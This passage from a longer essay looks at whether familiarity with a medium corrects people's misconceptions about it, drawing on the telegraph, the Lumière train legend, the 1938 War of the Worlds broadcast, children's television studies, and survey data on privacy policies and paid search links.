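Varley also defended spiritualism by pointing out that people had been wrong to laugh at the idea of an Atlantic telegraph. In 1871 he told Allen Thomson, an anatomist who had attacked spiritualism, that his proof of a "psychic force" was as conclusive as his proof that messages crossed the Atlantic. Noakes objects to historians who divide Varley into a rational engineer and a credulous séance-goer, because Varley used the same methods and rhetoric in both roles. But those methods did not necessarily lead to his conclusion. His business partner,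 the physicist William Thomson, knew the same cables and included spiritualism in what he called a "wretched superstition".

The idea that communication technologies were linked to spirits outlived the telegraph. In *Troubled by technology*, a history of late nineteenth-century asylums, Davies (2023) notes that commentators described phonograph recordings as dungeons of ghosts that haunted a room for as long as someone turned the crank. Jeffrey Sconce's *Haunted Media* (2000) follows the association between electronic media and the spirit world through wireless and into television. In the 1960s the Latvian psychologist Konstantin Raudive listened to tape recordings for the voices of the dead.

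The belief that the dead can speak through machines outlasted the telegraph. In 1970 almost nobody would have said that the dead used the telegraph, perhaps only because people had stopped using it themselves, but some would have said that the dead used tape recorders. A researcher who asked only about the telegraph could have wrongly concluded that familiarity had ended the belief. The number of believers may still have fallen a great deal, but the history of devices cannot show that. A survey would have to ask about both the old device and the newest one, and about whether the dead can speak through machines at all.

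### Wires and voices in the asylum

Davies found the same movement from device to device in patients' case notes. Asylums had been recording delusions about telephones and phonographs for years by 1897, when the American pathologist Louis Waldstein wrote that the hallucinations of the insane did not yet include them and predicted that they would in twenty years. Around 1886 James Maguire, aged 60, pulled down his fireplace looking for a telephone through which he thought he could hear his neighbours. In 1889 Henry Staples believed that telegraph wires over his head were carrying messages about his character, and Mary Jane Dunkling said that her inside was a phonograph and that she therefore had the spirit of prophecy. In 1903 a plumber in a Dublin asylum saw figures on his wall and said that a machine was throwing them there, like the moving pictures he had once seen in a music hall.

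Patients also feared that electricity could harm their bodies. Doctors used it as a treatment and people thought of it as a life force, so it seemed able to drain health as well as restore it. In 1908 Louisa Fleming, a dock worker's wife, worried that wires around and beneath her house were charging it with electricity. Two years later John McMullen, a factory labourer, thought that wires in his house were charging him.

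The records suggest that illness made these people feel persecuted by something unseen, and that they explained the feeling with whatever ideas their period offered. This fits the records better than the idea that the new machines drove them mad. By the end of the century, Davies writes, electricity had overtaken mesmerism as the main unseen force in patients' accounts. Conolly Norman, an Irish psychiatrist, remarked in 1905 that his patients' stories about phonographs closely resembled the machinery of witchcraft. Mathew Richardson's doctors blamed influenza for his mania, but he blamed a neighbour's electric machine and a fine wire through the wall.

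A device could still have made some people's illnesses worse. A Dublin butcher with several delusions said that his troubles began when he spoke into a phonograph to hear his own voice. To find out whether new devices caused illness, a researcher would need the rate of such illness before and after the devices arrived. Case notes do not give these rates, because they describe only the people an asylum admitted. Anyone studying delusions that involve chatbots would need the same comparison.

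Davies concludes that anxieties about technology were intense but usually brief, and that familiarity soon calmed them, except among severely ill patients, whose fears moved on to some newer object. This is plausible for the public, but asylum records are an odd place to look for evidence, since they leave out people whose fears passed at home. Fleming left her asylum after a few months, but she may have recovered from an illness without changing her mind about wiring. Some of the cases also don't fit a simple account in which familiarity ends fear, since the telegraph was fifty years old when Staples heard messages about his character in its wires.

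The telephone made some of these beliefs harder to judge. A patient who heard voices in a telegraph wire was certainly wrong, because the wire carried only coded signals. After the telephone arrived, a person alone in a room could really hear a distant speaker.

### A fear that faded without use

Fear of the telephone network faded in the United States, although few people used the part of it they feared. *The Wire Devils* (MacDougall, 2006) examines late nineteenth-century cartoons that drew telephone and telegraph companies as octopuses and spiders. One from 1888 shows bankers and doctors caught in the web of the Bell telephone company. MacDougall reads the cartoons as expressing fear of distant people and companies acting on local lives. This fear was not in itself a misconception, since the companies were powerful and did bring distant markets closer.

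Many Americans learned of long-distance communication from fiction, advertising or the press before they experienced it themselves. MacDougall describes a series of pulp novels from the 1890s to the 1910s in which criminals tap lines, forge messages and manipulate the stock market by wire. In 1906 the essayist Andrew Lang wrote that he knew telephones only from the kind of novel a man reads to fall asleep. AT&T answered these fears with a long advertising campaign that presented its network as a symbol of a united nation. MacDougall thinks this campaign probably did more than any other to calm them.

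Personal experience can hardly have ended people's fear of the national telephone network, since AT&T estimated that as late as 1935 fewer than 1.5 percent of calls crossed a state line. If MacDougall is right, people stopped fearing the network because they saw a friendlier picture of it, without necessarily understanding it any better. But cartoons and advertisements are evidence of what publishers and companies showed people, so historians cannot use them to separate the effect of the campaign from the arrival of a generation that had grown up with telephones.

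### Who told the stories

Electrical workers told many of the stories about ignorant customers, such as those who did not know what a telegram was, and telling them was a way to show their own knowledge. Marvin describes a trade that was anxious about its standing. Civil and mechanical engineers had professional societies and often a classical education, while the title "electrician" covered everyone from physicists to machine tenders. The United States census counted 12 electricians in 1860 and 50,717 in 1900. Experts set themselves apart by their command of technical texts and distrusted people who learned about electricity through their bodies, although experts did this too, as the cable-tasters show.

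The telegraph had its own humorous literature. Thompson's *Lightning Flashes and Electric Dashes* describes an anthology of the same name by William John Johnston, an operator who also edited the trade's leading journal. Telegraphers wrote the pieces in it. Harvard's *A little telegraph humor* (2018) quotes a guide to the illustrations in the 1877 edition. One illustration mocks "plugs", the better operators' sneering name for inexperienced ones. Operators evidently made fun of beginners in their own offices as well as members of the public.

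Marvin notes that some of the stories in her evidence describe real events, while others were invented but passed for real at the time. She treats the invented ones as useful because they show what people could imagine and what they feared. That is reasonable for a historian of attitudes, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how many people believed that wires were hollow, because a joke about an ignorant customer may be based on one real person or none.

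The record also favors the most stubborn and absurd errors, because quick corrections mostly went unrecorded. A customer who thought the wires were hollow, and learned better from a clerk the next day, had no reason to write it down, and neither did the clerk unless the exchange was funny. This makes the early public look more ignorant than it probably was, and any later improvement look larger.

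The jokes may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to learning. Once the telegraph was ordinary, a customer's odd idea about it was no longer news. Davies writes that most people accepted the new machines at once, even without knowing how they worked. Someone who sent telegrams all her life would have left no trace in the record, whether she never wondered what went along the wire or had the wrong idea about it.

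## Film, radio and television

Film has a similar story about naive early customers, and historians can check it more easily than the telegraph jokes. In the usual version, a Paris audience watched the Lumière brothers' fifty-second film of a train pulling into a station, thought the engine would come through the screen, and fled. Loiperdinger (2004), in *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, found this story in standard film histories and in German press coverage of the cinema's centenary. None of the histories cited a source from the time, so he looked for one.

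### A panic without witnesses

The Paris police files hold no record of a panic at the Lumière brothers' screenings, the literature on the screenings cites no newspaper report of one, and the brothers do not mention one in their published letters. Missing records are often weak evidence, but a panic at these screenings should have left some record. The brothers showed their films in a 180-seat basement billiard room at the foot of a steep staircase, while the next audience queued at the door. People running for that exit would have hurt one another, and the police or the newspapers would have heard about it.

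The picture was also hard to mistake for a real train, because it was grey, silent and less than three metres wide. It flickered badly, and the projector rattled just behind the audience. The date is doubtful too, because the Lumières showed no train film at their first paid screening in December 1895, and Louis Lumière did not shoot the version people know today until the summer of 1897.

Loiperdinger argues that the story of audiences panicking at a film of an approaching train grew out of figures of speech. In May 1896 the scientist Félix Regnault wrote in a Paris magazine that the locomotive grew until it looked "as if it were going to crush the audience". He also complained about jittery scenes and glaring spots, so he had hardly forgotten that he was watching a film. Two months later the writer Maxim Gorky warned Russian newspaper readers that the train would tear them to pieces, but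 added that it was only a train of shadows. Later writers repeated the threat without such qualifications.

Showmen helped spread the story that early film audiences panicked at the sight of an oncoming train. In New York, they once stationed paramedics with a stretcher at the entrance to the hall as a publicity stunt. In 1901 the British film-maker Robert Paul released a comedy about a countryman who runs away from a train on the screen, and other film-makers soon copied it. Like the old woman with the sauerkraut, such naive viewers may have been invented.

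One eyewitness did describe people running. Gustav Schönwald, a projectionist in Berlin in the spring of 1896, recalled twenty years later that spectators cried out when a horse reared, and that they left their seats when the train approached. He called their attitude naive, but he also wrote that they "played along", which suggests that some were enjoying themselves.

Loiperdinger accepts that the film startled people. Nobody had yet learned to watch moving photographs, and the engine grew so fast on the screen that it seemed to speed up while it was braking. The film historian Tom Gunning compares the sensation to a roller coaster, which frightens people who know they are safe. Paris audiences behaved as if they wanted a thrill, with daily takings at the billiard room rising from 600 francs to as much as 4,000 within a few months.

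### The night the Martians landed

The radio panic is more famous, and there is much better data about it. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast a play based on H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Orson Welles, who directed and starred in it, presented the first part as dance music interrupted by news bulletins, in which Martians landed in New Jersey and destroyed everything in their way. The next morning, newspapers reported terror across the country.

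On the night of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds," the ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households to ask what they were listening to. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reported in Slate (2013) that two percent named the play, Welles or something else that pointed to CBS, and nobody mentioned a news broadcast. The other 98 percent were listening to something else or to nothing. Welles was competing with the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen, who had one of the most popular shows in the country.

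The survey is good evidence that the audience was small but weaker evidence about what listeners believed, because 2 percent of 5,000 is only about a hundred households. If 3 percent of listening households had taken the play for news, a sample of a hundred would have included none of them about one time in twenty. Hooper may also have failed to reach frightened listeners because they were using their telephones.

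Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, reached much larger numbers in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that six million people heard the play and that 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed", according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. His audience figure relied on an American Institute of Public Opinion poll taken six weeks after the broadcast. He admitted that it was more than twice as high as any other measure, but he preferred it because the poll covered small communities and homes without telephones, which the ratings companies tended to miss. That was a fair reason, but by the time of the poll people had been reading about the panic for weeks, and some may have falsely remembered listening.

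Pooley and Socolow also object to Cantril's wording, because radio plays regularly frightened and excited listeners who did not then run into the street. Other writers soon stopped distinguishing frightened listeners from those who acted on their fear. Time's *Radio*, a review of Cantril's book, described the 1.2 million as people who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. Potter's *“Jitterbugs” and “Crack-pots”* (2003), published in the US National Archives' magazine, still said that at least a million of an audience of nine to twelve million were "scared into some sort of action".

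Pooley and Socolow's *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018) puts the number of Americans who panicked enough to flee outside at fewer than fifty. Cantril's 1.2 million counts people who felt alarm, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other, but the public remembers people fleeing. Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of a case caused by the broadcast. Socolow's *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* adds that the well-known photograph of a farmer with a gun, ready for the Martians, was staged for *Life* magazine.

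Cantril's team also interviewed 135 listeners at length, and Potter notes that they knew beforehand that 100 of these had been upset. The interviews were a sensible way to find out why people became frightened, but they could not show how many did. The most useful idea from them was "checking up". Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, credit it to Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners in the first weeks and got little recognition for it. To check whether the broadcast was real, some people looked out of the window, tried another station or read the radio listings in the newspaper. The television host Steve Allen, whose recollection WNYC Studios broadcast, rushed to a Chicago hotel lobby with his mother and aunt. They found people reading and dozing, and it seemed to him unlikely that the world was ending.

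These listeners corrected a false belief within minutes by checking something other than the radio. They could do so because a Martian invasion would have many effects that anyone could check. If they had only kept listening to CBS, they would have heard more reports of the invasion.

### Those who believed it

A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a book about the *War of the Worlds* broadcast, accepts that the mass panic was largely a myth but argues that the real alarm some listeners felt is worth explaining. He read nearly two thousand letters sent to Welles and to the Federal Communications Commission, the government's broadcasting regulator. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) retells his account of a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape. Potter quotes the city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, who complained that the broadcast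 had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours.

The letters cannot show what percentage of listeners were frightened, because people choose whether to write. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that only a small share of the letters came from people the play had really scared, and that most writers wanted to say it had not frightened them.

A survey for CBS gives a better idea. Fieldworkers began it the next morning and interviewed 920 people who had heard the play. Socolow told WNYC Studios that those who heard it knew it was a drama. But Cantril, writing about the same survey in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940), said that 42 percent of these listeners had tuned in late, and that latecomers were much more likely to take the play for news. Another 54 people, about 6 percent of the sample, had listened from the beginning, when an announcer introduced the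 play, and still thought it was news.

CBS never published the full data, so the total remains uncertain. Most likely, a minority of a fairly small audience believed the bulletins for some minutes, and hardly any of them did anything drastic.

### Misled by knowing the medium

According to Cantril, 33 of the 54 people who heard the introduction and still took the play for news said that the interruption had seemed authentic. They had tuned in for a play and thought that the network had broken into it with a bulletin. The networks had repeatedly interrupted programs with bulletins a month earlier, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia.

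In his Smithsonian magazine article *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, Schwartz describes another way the script could mislead listeners. Americans expected a play to stop on the half hour for station identification, but stations skipped that break for real breaking news. Welles's team had hurriedly lengthened the first act, which pushed the break to about forty minutes into the show. A listener who was unsure at 8:25 would have become surer of the invasion when no break came at 8:30.

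The missing station break was evidence of news, so these listeners reasoned well. Someone who had never heard a radio would not have known about bulletins or station breaks and could not have made this mistake. Daily use had taught these listeners how genuine news sounded, and Welles's team imitated it.

Other knowledge also protected people. Cantril's book mentions an eleven-year-old girl who recognised Welles's voice from the crime series *The Shadow*. *America's original fake-news outrage* (Salon, 2015), an extract from Schwartz's book, counts 24 surviving letters from people under eighteen. Nineteen show no sign of fright, and five came from children who had believed the play. Schwartz suggests that children knew radio drama and Buck Rogers better than their parents did. That may be right, but 24 letters are too few to show that children did better than adults, and children who had been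 fooled may not have wanted to write.

Education mattered too. Time reports that, among listeners who at first took the play for news, those who had been to college were twice as likely to realize it was fiction as those who had only finished grade school. If the difference comes from a habit of checking, it has little to do with time spent listening to the radio.

### An exaggerated starting point

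People often use the train film and the Martian broadcast to argue that audiences learn, claiming that early ones ran away and modern ones know better. That argument depends heavily on how many people each medium fooled at first.

An exaggerated account of an early audience can make a later audience seem to have learned something when it has only been measured properly. Suppose a television hoax today convinced 1 percent of its viewers. That would be enormous progress compared with a nation in panic, and moderate progress compared with the CBS survey, in which at least 6 percent of listeners took the play for news. It would be no progress compared with the Hooper survey, in which none of about a hundred listening households mentioned news.

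Socolow thinks the story of the Martian panic lasts partly because it flatters the people who tell it, who are sure they would not have been fooled by the broadcast. Newspapers had a motive to spread the story, since radio was taking their advertisers, although Schwartz doubts this explanation because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Broadcasters also had reason to keep the story alive, because advertisers could take it as evidence that radio could move the masses. CBS celebrated the broadcast on the network's 75th anniversary in 2003.

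In 2013 a documentary on American public television and an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab* both presented the panic over the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast largely as fact. The belief that early audiences were helpless is itself a misconception about media, and it has survived 75 years of listening and viewing. Familiarity with radio and television could not correct it, because using them does not teach people how audiences behaved in 1938.

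### Popcorn in the television set

Unlike the audiences of legend, small children do give answers that suggest they think things on a screen are really there. *Do young children think of television images as pictures or real objects?* (Flavell, Flavell and colleagues, 1990) reports three studies of three- and four-year-olds, which included the same popcorn question as Reeves and Nass's opening story. Three-year-olds tended to say that the popcorn would spill if the television were turned upside down, while four-year-olds clearly understood that they were looking at a picture.

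Flavell and colleagues thought that the younger children had trouble distinguishing a picture from the thing it shows. They did not conclude that three-year-olds think there is popcorn in the television set. A child who hears "Would the popcorn spill?" may answer about real popcorn, which does spill. In that case, the child's "yes" is a poor guide to what the child believes.

Claxton (2011), in *An investigation of preschoolers' misattributions of the properties of two‐dimensional images*, supported this doubt with a different task. She showed children aged three and a half and four and a half a real object beside its television image and asked them to compare the two. They did better and no longer credited the image with the object's properties. They also did better when she paired the televised image with a photograph of the same object. She suggests that children may have been using the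 picture to talk about the object and may have misunderstood the experimenter's question.

Younger children make the opposite mistake. *The medium can obscure the message* (1998) describes experiments in which children watched on a monitor as somebody hid a toy in the next room, and then went to look for it. Children of two and a half usually found it, while two-year-olds did not. Other two-year-olds did much better when they watched through a window, and also when the experimenters placed the monitor behind the window so that the children thought they were seeing the room itself. They could use the picture only when they did not know it was one, so the difficulty at two is mainly that children do not connect what is on a screen with the world around them.

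Understanding that a programme is made up takes longer. Chandler, in *Children's Understanding of What is 'Real' on Television*, reviews studies from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and these are some of the results:

| What the child has to understand | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Which characters are humans, puppets or cartoons, consistently | 15 percent at about six | 85 percent at about ten |
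| That actors play the characters | 58 percent did not understand this at five or six | 65 percent understood it completely at eleven or twelve |
| That the form of a news programme is a sign that events are real | 10 percent mentioned it at five or six | 57 percent mentioned it at eleven or twelve |

In one of the most cited of these studies, Robert Hawkins gave questionnaires to 153 children aged four to twelve. He found that children over eight rarely thought of television as a "magic window" through which they watched real life. Other researchers in the review judged that, by about ten, children distinguish fact from fiction on television about as accurately as adults.

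### Age or viewing

Most of the evidence suggests that these children became more accurate because they were growing up, rather than because they were watching a great deal of television. One study in Chandler's review gave 64 children aged six and seven standard tests of whether they understood that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes. Those who passed were also better at judging what was real on television. Another study, of 36 children aged six to twelve, found no relationship between familiarity with television and the ability to tell reality from fantasy.

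Heavy viewers may even have more misconceptions about television. In a study of 201 children aged eight to twelve in suburban Michigan, heavy viewers thought television was more realistic than the other children did. But the effect may run in the other direction, as it may with heavy chatbot users, since children who find television realistic may watch more of it.

None of this rules out an effect of viewing. Thirty-six children are too few to reveal a small effect, and a ten-year-old has also had four more years of television than a six-year-old. To separate the effects of age and viewing, researchers would have to compare children of the same age who had watched very different amounts, ideally for reasons outside their control, such as television arriving late in their town. Viewing must teach children some things, such as what a news studio looks like, but it seems to do so mainly once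 they are old enough to understand that someone made the programme.

However, Hawkins also found that as children grew older, they considered television's portrayal of families more realistic. A child can work out that Superman's flying is a trick by thinking about how people would film it, but it is much harder to judge whether a television family is typical, because children see inside few homes other than their own. Experience can therefore correct the belief that television characters are alive while leaving unchanged, or even strengthening, the less obvious belief that people generally live like them.

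### Friends who do not know the viewer exists

Adults know that actors play the characters, but many still feel close to them. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this in their 1956 article *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*. They wrote mainly about hosts, announcers and quizmasters, who look into the camera, chat as if to one person and appear at the same time every week. Regular viewers learn such a performer's habits and jokes, and feel something like friendship. Horton and Wohl called this a para-social relationship and described it as "intimacy at a distance". It is one-sided, since the performer doesn't know that the individual viewer exists.

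Horton and Wohl's most striking case was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme of the early 1950s in which a woman with a caressing voice talked to each male listener as if they were alone together. Thousands of men wrote to her proposing marriage. Some may have been joking or playing along, but others had perhaps started to believe in the relationship. Horton and Wohl did not regard the ordinary viewer as deluded. They thought that for most people such bonds supplemented a normal social life, and that the bonds became a problem when they replaced it.

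Viewers' bonds with television hosts depend on familiarity. A host seen once is still a stranger, and it takes months of regular viewing for one to feel like an old friend. Familiarity therefore strengthens the response. It does not correct a false belief, because most viewers never thought that the host knew them.

People often cite the letters sent to Marcus Welby, the doctor Robert Young played on American television from 1969 to 1976, as evidence that adults confuse television with life. Viewers supposedly sent Welby a quarter of a million letters in the show's first five years, most of them asking for medical advice. Later writers usually take the figure from *Living with Television*, a 1976 article by the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross. The figure tends to appear without any account of who read and sorted the letters, so the claim that most of them asked for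 advice is hard to check.

The total is small for a programme that reached some 18 million homes at its peak in the 1970–71 season. It works out at about a thousand letters a week. Even if every letter had come from a different home and asked for medical advice, fewer than one and a half percent of those homes would have written. Those who did ask for advice may have believed Dr Welby was real, but may equally have hoped that the actor or the programme's medical advisers would pass the question to a real doctor. The letters are better evidence that people trusted the character than that they thought he existed.

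Studies of viewers who lose a favourite character show the bond more directly. In a 2004 study, the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would feel if their favourite television characters went off the air. They expected to feel much as people do when a relationship ends, and those with the strongest bonds expected to feel worst. After the last episode of the comedy *Friends*, Keren Eyal and Cohen surveyed 279 students. The strength of a student's bond with a favourite character was the best predictor of distress, and lonelier students also reported more distress. The students almost certainly knew the characters were fictional, since the actors had been giving interviews about their contracts for years.

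Schwartz writes that *The War of the Worlds* terrified many listeners who never forgot that it was a play. A person can respond strongly to something on the radio or on a screen while holding an accurate belief about it, much as Reeves and Nass reported of people and computers. Counting screams, tears or letters is therefore a poor way to measure how common misconceptions are.

Knowing that something is made up may still change how people react to it, even though the viewers of *Friends* grieved anyway. In an experiment that Chandler describes, Seymour Feshbach showed children aged nine to eleven the same six-minute film of violence on a university campus. He told half of them that it came from the news and the other half that it was fiction. Each child could then use unpleasant noise to punish another player's mistakes in a guessing game. Compared with children who had seen no film, those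 who thought they had seen news behaved more aggressively and those who thought they had seen fiction behaved less aggressively. Only forty children saw the film, however, and the one test given both before and after it showed no significant change.

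## Surveys of internet users from 2003 to 2026

The internet allows a better test than the telegraph or the Martian broadcast. Nobody counted the people who thought that telegraph wires were hollow, and the surveys about the broadcast cover a single night. For the internet, researchers have asked large national samples much the same factual questions every few years since 2003, while going online became an ordinary part of life. In Britain, 88 percent of adults were online by the time of *Adults’ media use and attitudes report 2018* (2018), from the communications regulator Ofcom.

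Each survey used a new sample, so comparing them can show whether a belief became rarer in the population but not whether any one person gave it up. Still, the average user had many more years of experience in 2022 than in 2003. If ordinary use corrected a misconception, the share of people holding it should have fallen substantially.

The most useful records cover two functional misconceptions, one about what a privacy policy promises and the other about why certain links appear at the top of search results.

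### What a privacy policy promises

A privacy policy describes how a website or app collects, uses and shares information about its visitors. It does not have to promise to keep that information private, and many companies state in theirs that they share or even sell it. *Persistent Misperceptions*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, compared six national surveys that tested whether American internet users knew this. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania ran five of them, and Pew Research Center ran the other. The percentages leave out people who were unsure or did not answer.

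| Year | What the statement said a privacy policy means | Wrongly accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The site will not share my information (agree or disagree) | 59 percent |
| 2005 | The site will not share my information (true or false) | 71 percent |
| 2009 | The site cannot share my information unless I give permission | 73 percent |
| 2012 | The same as in 2009 | 65 percent |
| 2014 (Pew) | The company keeps all the information it collects confidential | 54 percent |
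| 2015 | The site will not share my information without my permission | 63 percent |

Differences between the questions probably explain much of the misconception's apparent spread until 2009, decline by 2014 and later return. The 12-point jump between 2003 and 2005 coincided with a switch from "agree or disagree" to "true or false". Pew's statement was unusually strict, since a person who expected a policy to give some protection could still doubt that it "ensures" the confidentiality of "all" the information.

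Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don’t know what a privacy policy is* compared Pew's result with one from 2003 and concluded that little had changed in a decade. The statements used in the two surveys differ too much to support that conclusion.

Only the 2009, 2012 and 2015 surveys asked the question in nearly the same words. The share of wrong answers in those surveys fell from 73.4 to 65.2 and then to 62.7 percent, a statistically significant decline. Turow and his co-authors nevertheless stress that the misconception persists, because most people in every survey answered incorrectly.

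In a fourth survey, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues put the 2015 statement to 2,014 American internet users in August and September 2022. They report that 56 percent were wrong, but this figure includes people who said they didn't know, so it isn't directly comparable with the 63 percent from 2015. Leaving those people out gives about 43 percent.

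Counting everyone in all four surveys makes the change easier to judge. The first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages and numbers of respondents.

| Survey | Accepted the statement (wrong) | Rejected it (right) | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, by telephone | 62 percent | 22 percent | 16 percent |
| 2012, by telephone | 53 percent | 28 percent | 18 percent |
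| 2015, by telephone | 58 percent | 35 percent | 7 percent |
| 2022, almost all on the web | 33 percent | 44 percent | 23 percent |

Wrong answers fell sharply after 2015, partly because more people said they didn't know. Clicking "don't know" on a web page is easier than admitting it to a telephone interviewer, which can be embarrassing. Some of the people who guessed "true" in 2015 would probably have clicked "don't know" in 2022.

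The share of right answers is a better guide, and it doubled in thirteen years. The change of method could have raised or lowered it, since web respondents can look up an answer but are also less likely to make a lucky guess. Americans probably learned something about privacy policies, but slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had been using the term "privacy policy" in its press releases since 1998, and 24 years later fewer than half of internet users knew what it meant.

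Between 2009 and 2015, Turow, Hennessy and Draper found no significant difference between age groups in who knew the answer, even though younger people had grown up with the internet, and every group improved at about the same pace. Graduates did better than people who had left education after high school, and people earning $100,000 or more did better than those on the lowest incomes. The surveys did not measure skill or access consistently, so the researchers could not test whether more practised users did better.

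People who misread the label were more likely to think that existing laws and business practices gave consumers reasonable protection. In both 2009 and 2012, 62 percent of them thought so. Among those who knew what a privacy policy was, the share was 44 percent in 2009 and 40 percent in 2012. Adults under 25 who misread the label were especially likely to hold this view. People may feel protected because they misunderstand the label, or they may assume the label has legal force because they trust the law.

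### Paid links at the top of the page

Ofcom has tested the other misconception by showing people who use search engines a picture of Google's results for "walking boots" and asking why the first few links are at the top. The right answer is that companies paid for them to be there. The wrong answers are that they are the most relevant or the most popular results.

Respondents can choose more than one answer, and Ofcom counts them as right only if they choose payment alone. Ofcom (2016) reported that half of search engine users could not identify the paid links. The trade press eagerly reported the figure, but MediaPost's *Really?* dismissed the headline as exaggerated. ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results* explains that 60 percent of respondents recognised the links as paid, but only 49 percent gave that answer alone.

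The critics' objection was reasonable. A boot seller's paid link is both an advertisement and relevant to a search for boots, so someone who chooses both answers has misunderstood very little. By the looser measure, about 40 percent of search users still did not recognise the links as advertising, a large share given that Google had marked each one with the word "Ad" in a coloured box.

The strict score has changed little since. It was 49 percent in both 2015 and 2019, according to Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use & Attitudes report 2020* (2020). Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) gives 48 percent for 2018, 54 percent for 2023 and 51 percent for 2024. Price's *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (2026) gives 52 percent for autumn 2025.

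The test changed in at least three ways over those ten years. Ofcom changed its picture when Google replaced the coloured box with the word "Sponsored". Ofcom's early interviewers showed respondents a printed card, but by 2024 it gave the test to an online panel, whose members are probably more used to the internet than most people. It changed the method again for the autumn 2025 survey, and Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes this year's trends as only indicative.

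These changes could have hidden a real improvement or decline. For instance, a vaguer label might have cancelled out the effect of what users had learned. But to hide a large improvement, the changes would have had to offset it almost exactly in survey after survey.

Too few newcomers came online to hold the average down while everyone else improved. The share of British adults who did not use the internet was 14 percent in 2014 and 13 percent in 2019, so the people tested in 2019 came mostly from the same population as in 2015, with four more years of practice.

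Changes in the devices people used explain little more. In 2019, 44 percent of people who went online only by smartphone recognised the paid links, compared with 61 percent of other users (apparently by the looser measure). Smartphone-only users had grown from 3 to 11 percent of adults in five years, which would have lowered the overall recognition rate by only one or two points.

### New users and old ones

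The best evidence that people learn something about search pages through use comes from the mid-2010s. Ofcom compared people who had first gone online less than five years earlier with those who had been online longer. Of the established users, 51 percent gave only the correct answer, compared with 34 percent of the newer users. The newer users were also more likely to think that the top links were the best or most relevant results (35 percent against 21 percent).

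Only 160 of the people tested were newer users, but a gap of 17 points is too large to be a sampling accident. But it may have causes other than experience. By 2015 most British people had been online for years, so newer users were an unusual group. Adults who were still offline tended to be older and poorer, and many newer users had probably been in that group until recently.

If experience caused the whole gap and every newer user caught up, the total score would rise from 49 to 51 percent, because there were seven established users for each newer one. Ofcom's 2024 score was 51 percent. The exact match is probably luck, but it shows how both findings can be true. People may learn to spot advertisements in their first few years online and then stop learning, with about half still getting the answer wrong.

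Growing up with the internet did not prevent misconceptions either. In 2024, 59 percent of search users over 65 passed the test, compared with 37 percent of those aged 16 to 24. When Ofcom showed people an Instagram post in which David Beckham promoted a watch, 86 percent of the over-65s understood that the company had paid him, compared with 68 percent of the youngest group.

These results do not show that people understand the internet better with age. Five years earlier, the over-75s had done worst on the search test, with 40 percent passing, compared with 44 percent of 16-to-24-year-olds. Pensioners who join an online panel may be unusually practised for their age, which would raise the older group's score in 2024. Price gives the youngest group 52 percent for 2025, a gain of fifteen points in one year. That is too fast for learning, so it probably reflects the new survey method or an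 error in the summary. Young people were also the best at recognising a fake social media profile in 2024, at 86 percent against 73 percent for the over-65s.

Confidence bears little relation to these scores. People who are comfortable using search engines have little reason to question the links at the top of the page. In 2017, 84 percent of internet users were sure that they could recognise online advertising, according to the News Media Association (2017), while 48 percent of adults passed the search test. In 2025 the figures were 81 and 52 percent. Ofcom found that four in ten search users were confident but wrong in 2024, as were just over half of those aged 16 to 24.

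A related misconception, that a website must be accurate and unbiased if a search engine lists it, has become more common. The share of search users who believed this rose from 20 percent in 2018 to 23 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024. The wider use of online panels may account for some of the rise, but there is no sign that the misconception faded as people gained more years of experience with search engines.

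Awareness of recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what each person sees on an app or site, has instead grown, from 81 percent of British internet users in 2023 to 85 percent in 2024. The survey measures only whether people have heard of these algorithms, so the increase doesn't show that misconceptions about them have faded. Knowledge of how companies collect information about internet users did not grow between 2018 and 2024. The share of online adults who knew that companies use cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser, for this purpose went from 71 to 68 percent, and the share who knew that companies collect information from social media accounts went from 60 to 58 percent.

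How people use the internet may matter more than how much they use it. In the foreword to the 2026 edition of its annual report, Ofcom notes that people who do a wider range of things online, and who are confident in particular skills, tend to judge more reliably what they see. Someone who shops, banks, fills in official forms and reads the news online sees a wider variety of pages than someone who only watches videos. But people with more education may both do more online and judge better, so the correlation does not show that doing a wider range of things improves judgement.

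### Why use does not expose the error

Someone who thinks a privacy policy forbids a site from sharing her data is in the same position as the chatbot user who thinks nobody reads the conversations. If the company sells her data, she doesn't see the sale. She may later get an advertisement that depends on it, but she can't trace the advertisement back to the sale.

Search users can overlook their mistakes for a different reason. Someone who mistakes a paid link for the best result clicks on it and buys boots that may be perfectly good. He never sees the page without the advertisements, so he doesn't know whether he missed a cheaper pair.

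The text of a privacy policy corrects the privacy misconception, but hardly anyone reads it. Turow, Hennessy and Draper cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 25 days a year. Most people see only the label, and in ordinary English a "privacy policy" sounds like a policy of protecting privacy. Because this misreading is reasonable, each new user is likely to arrive at it independently.

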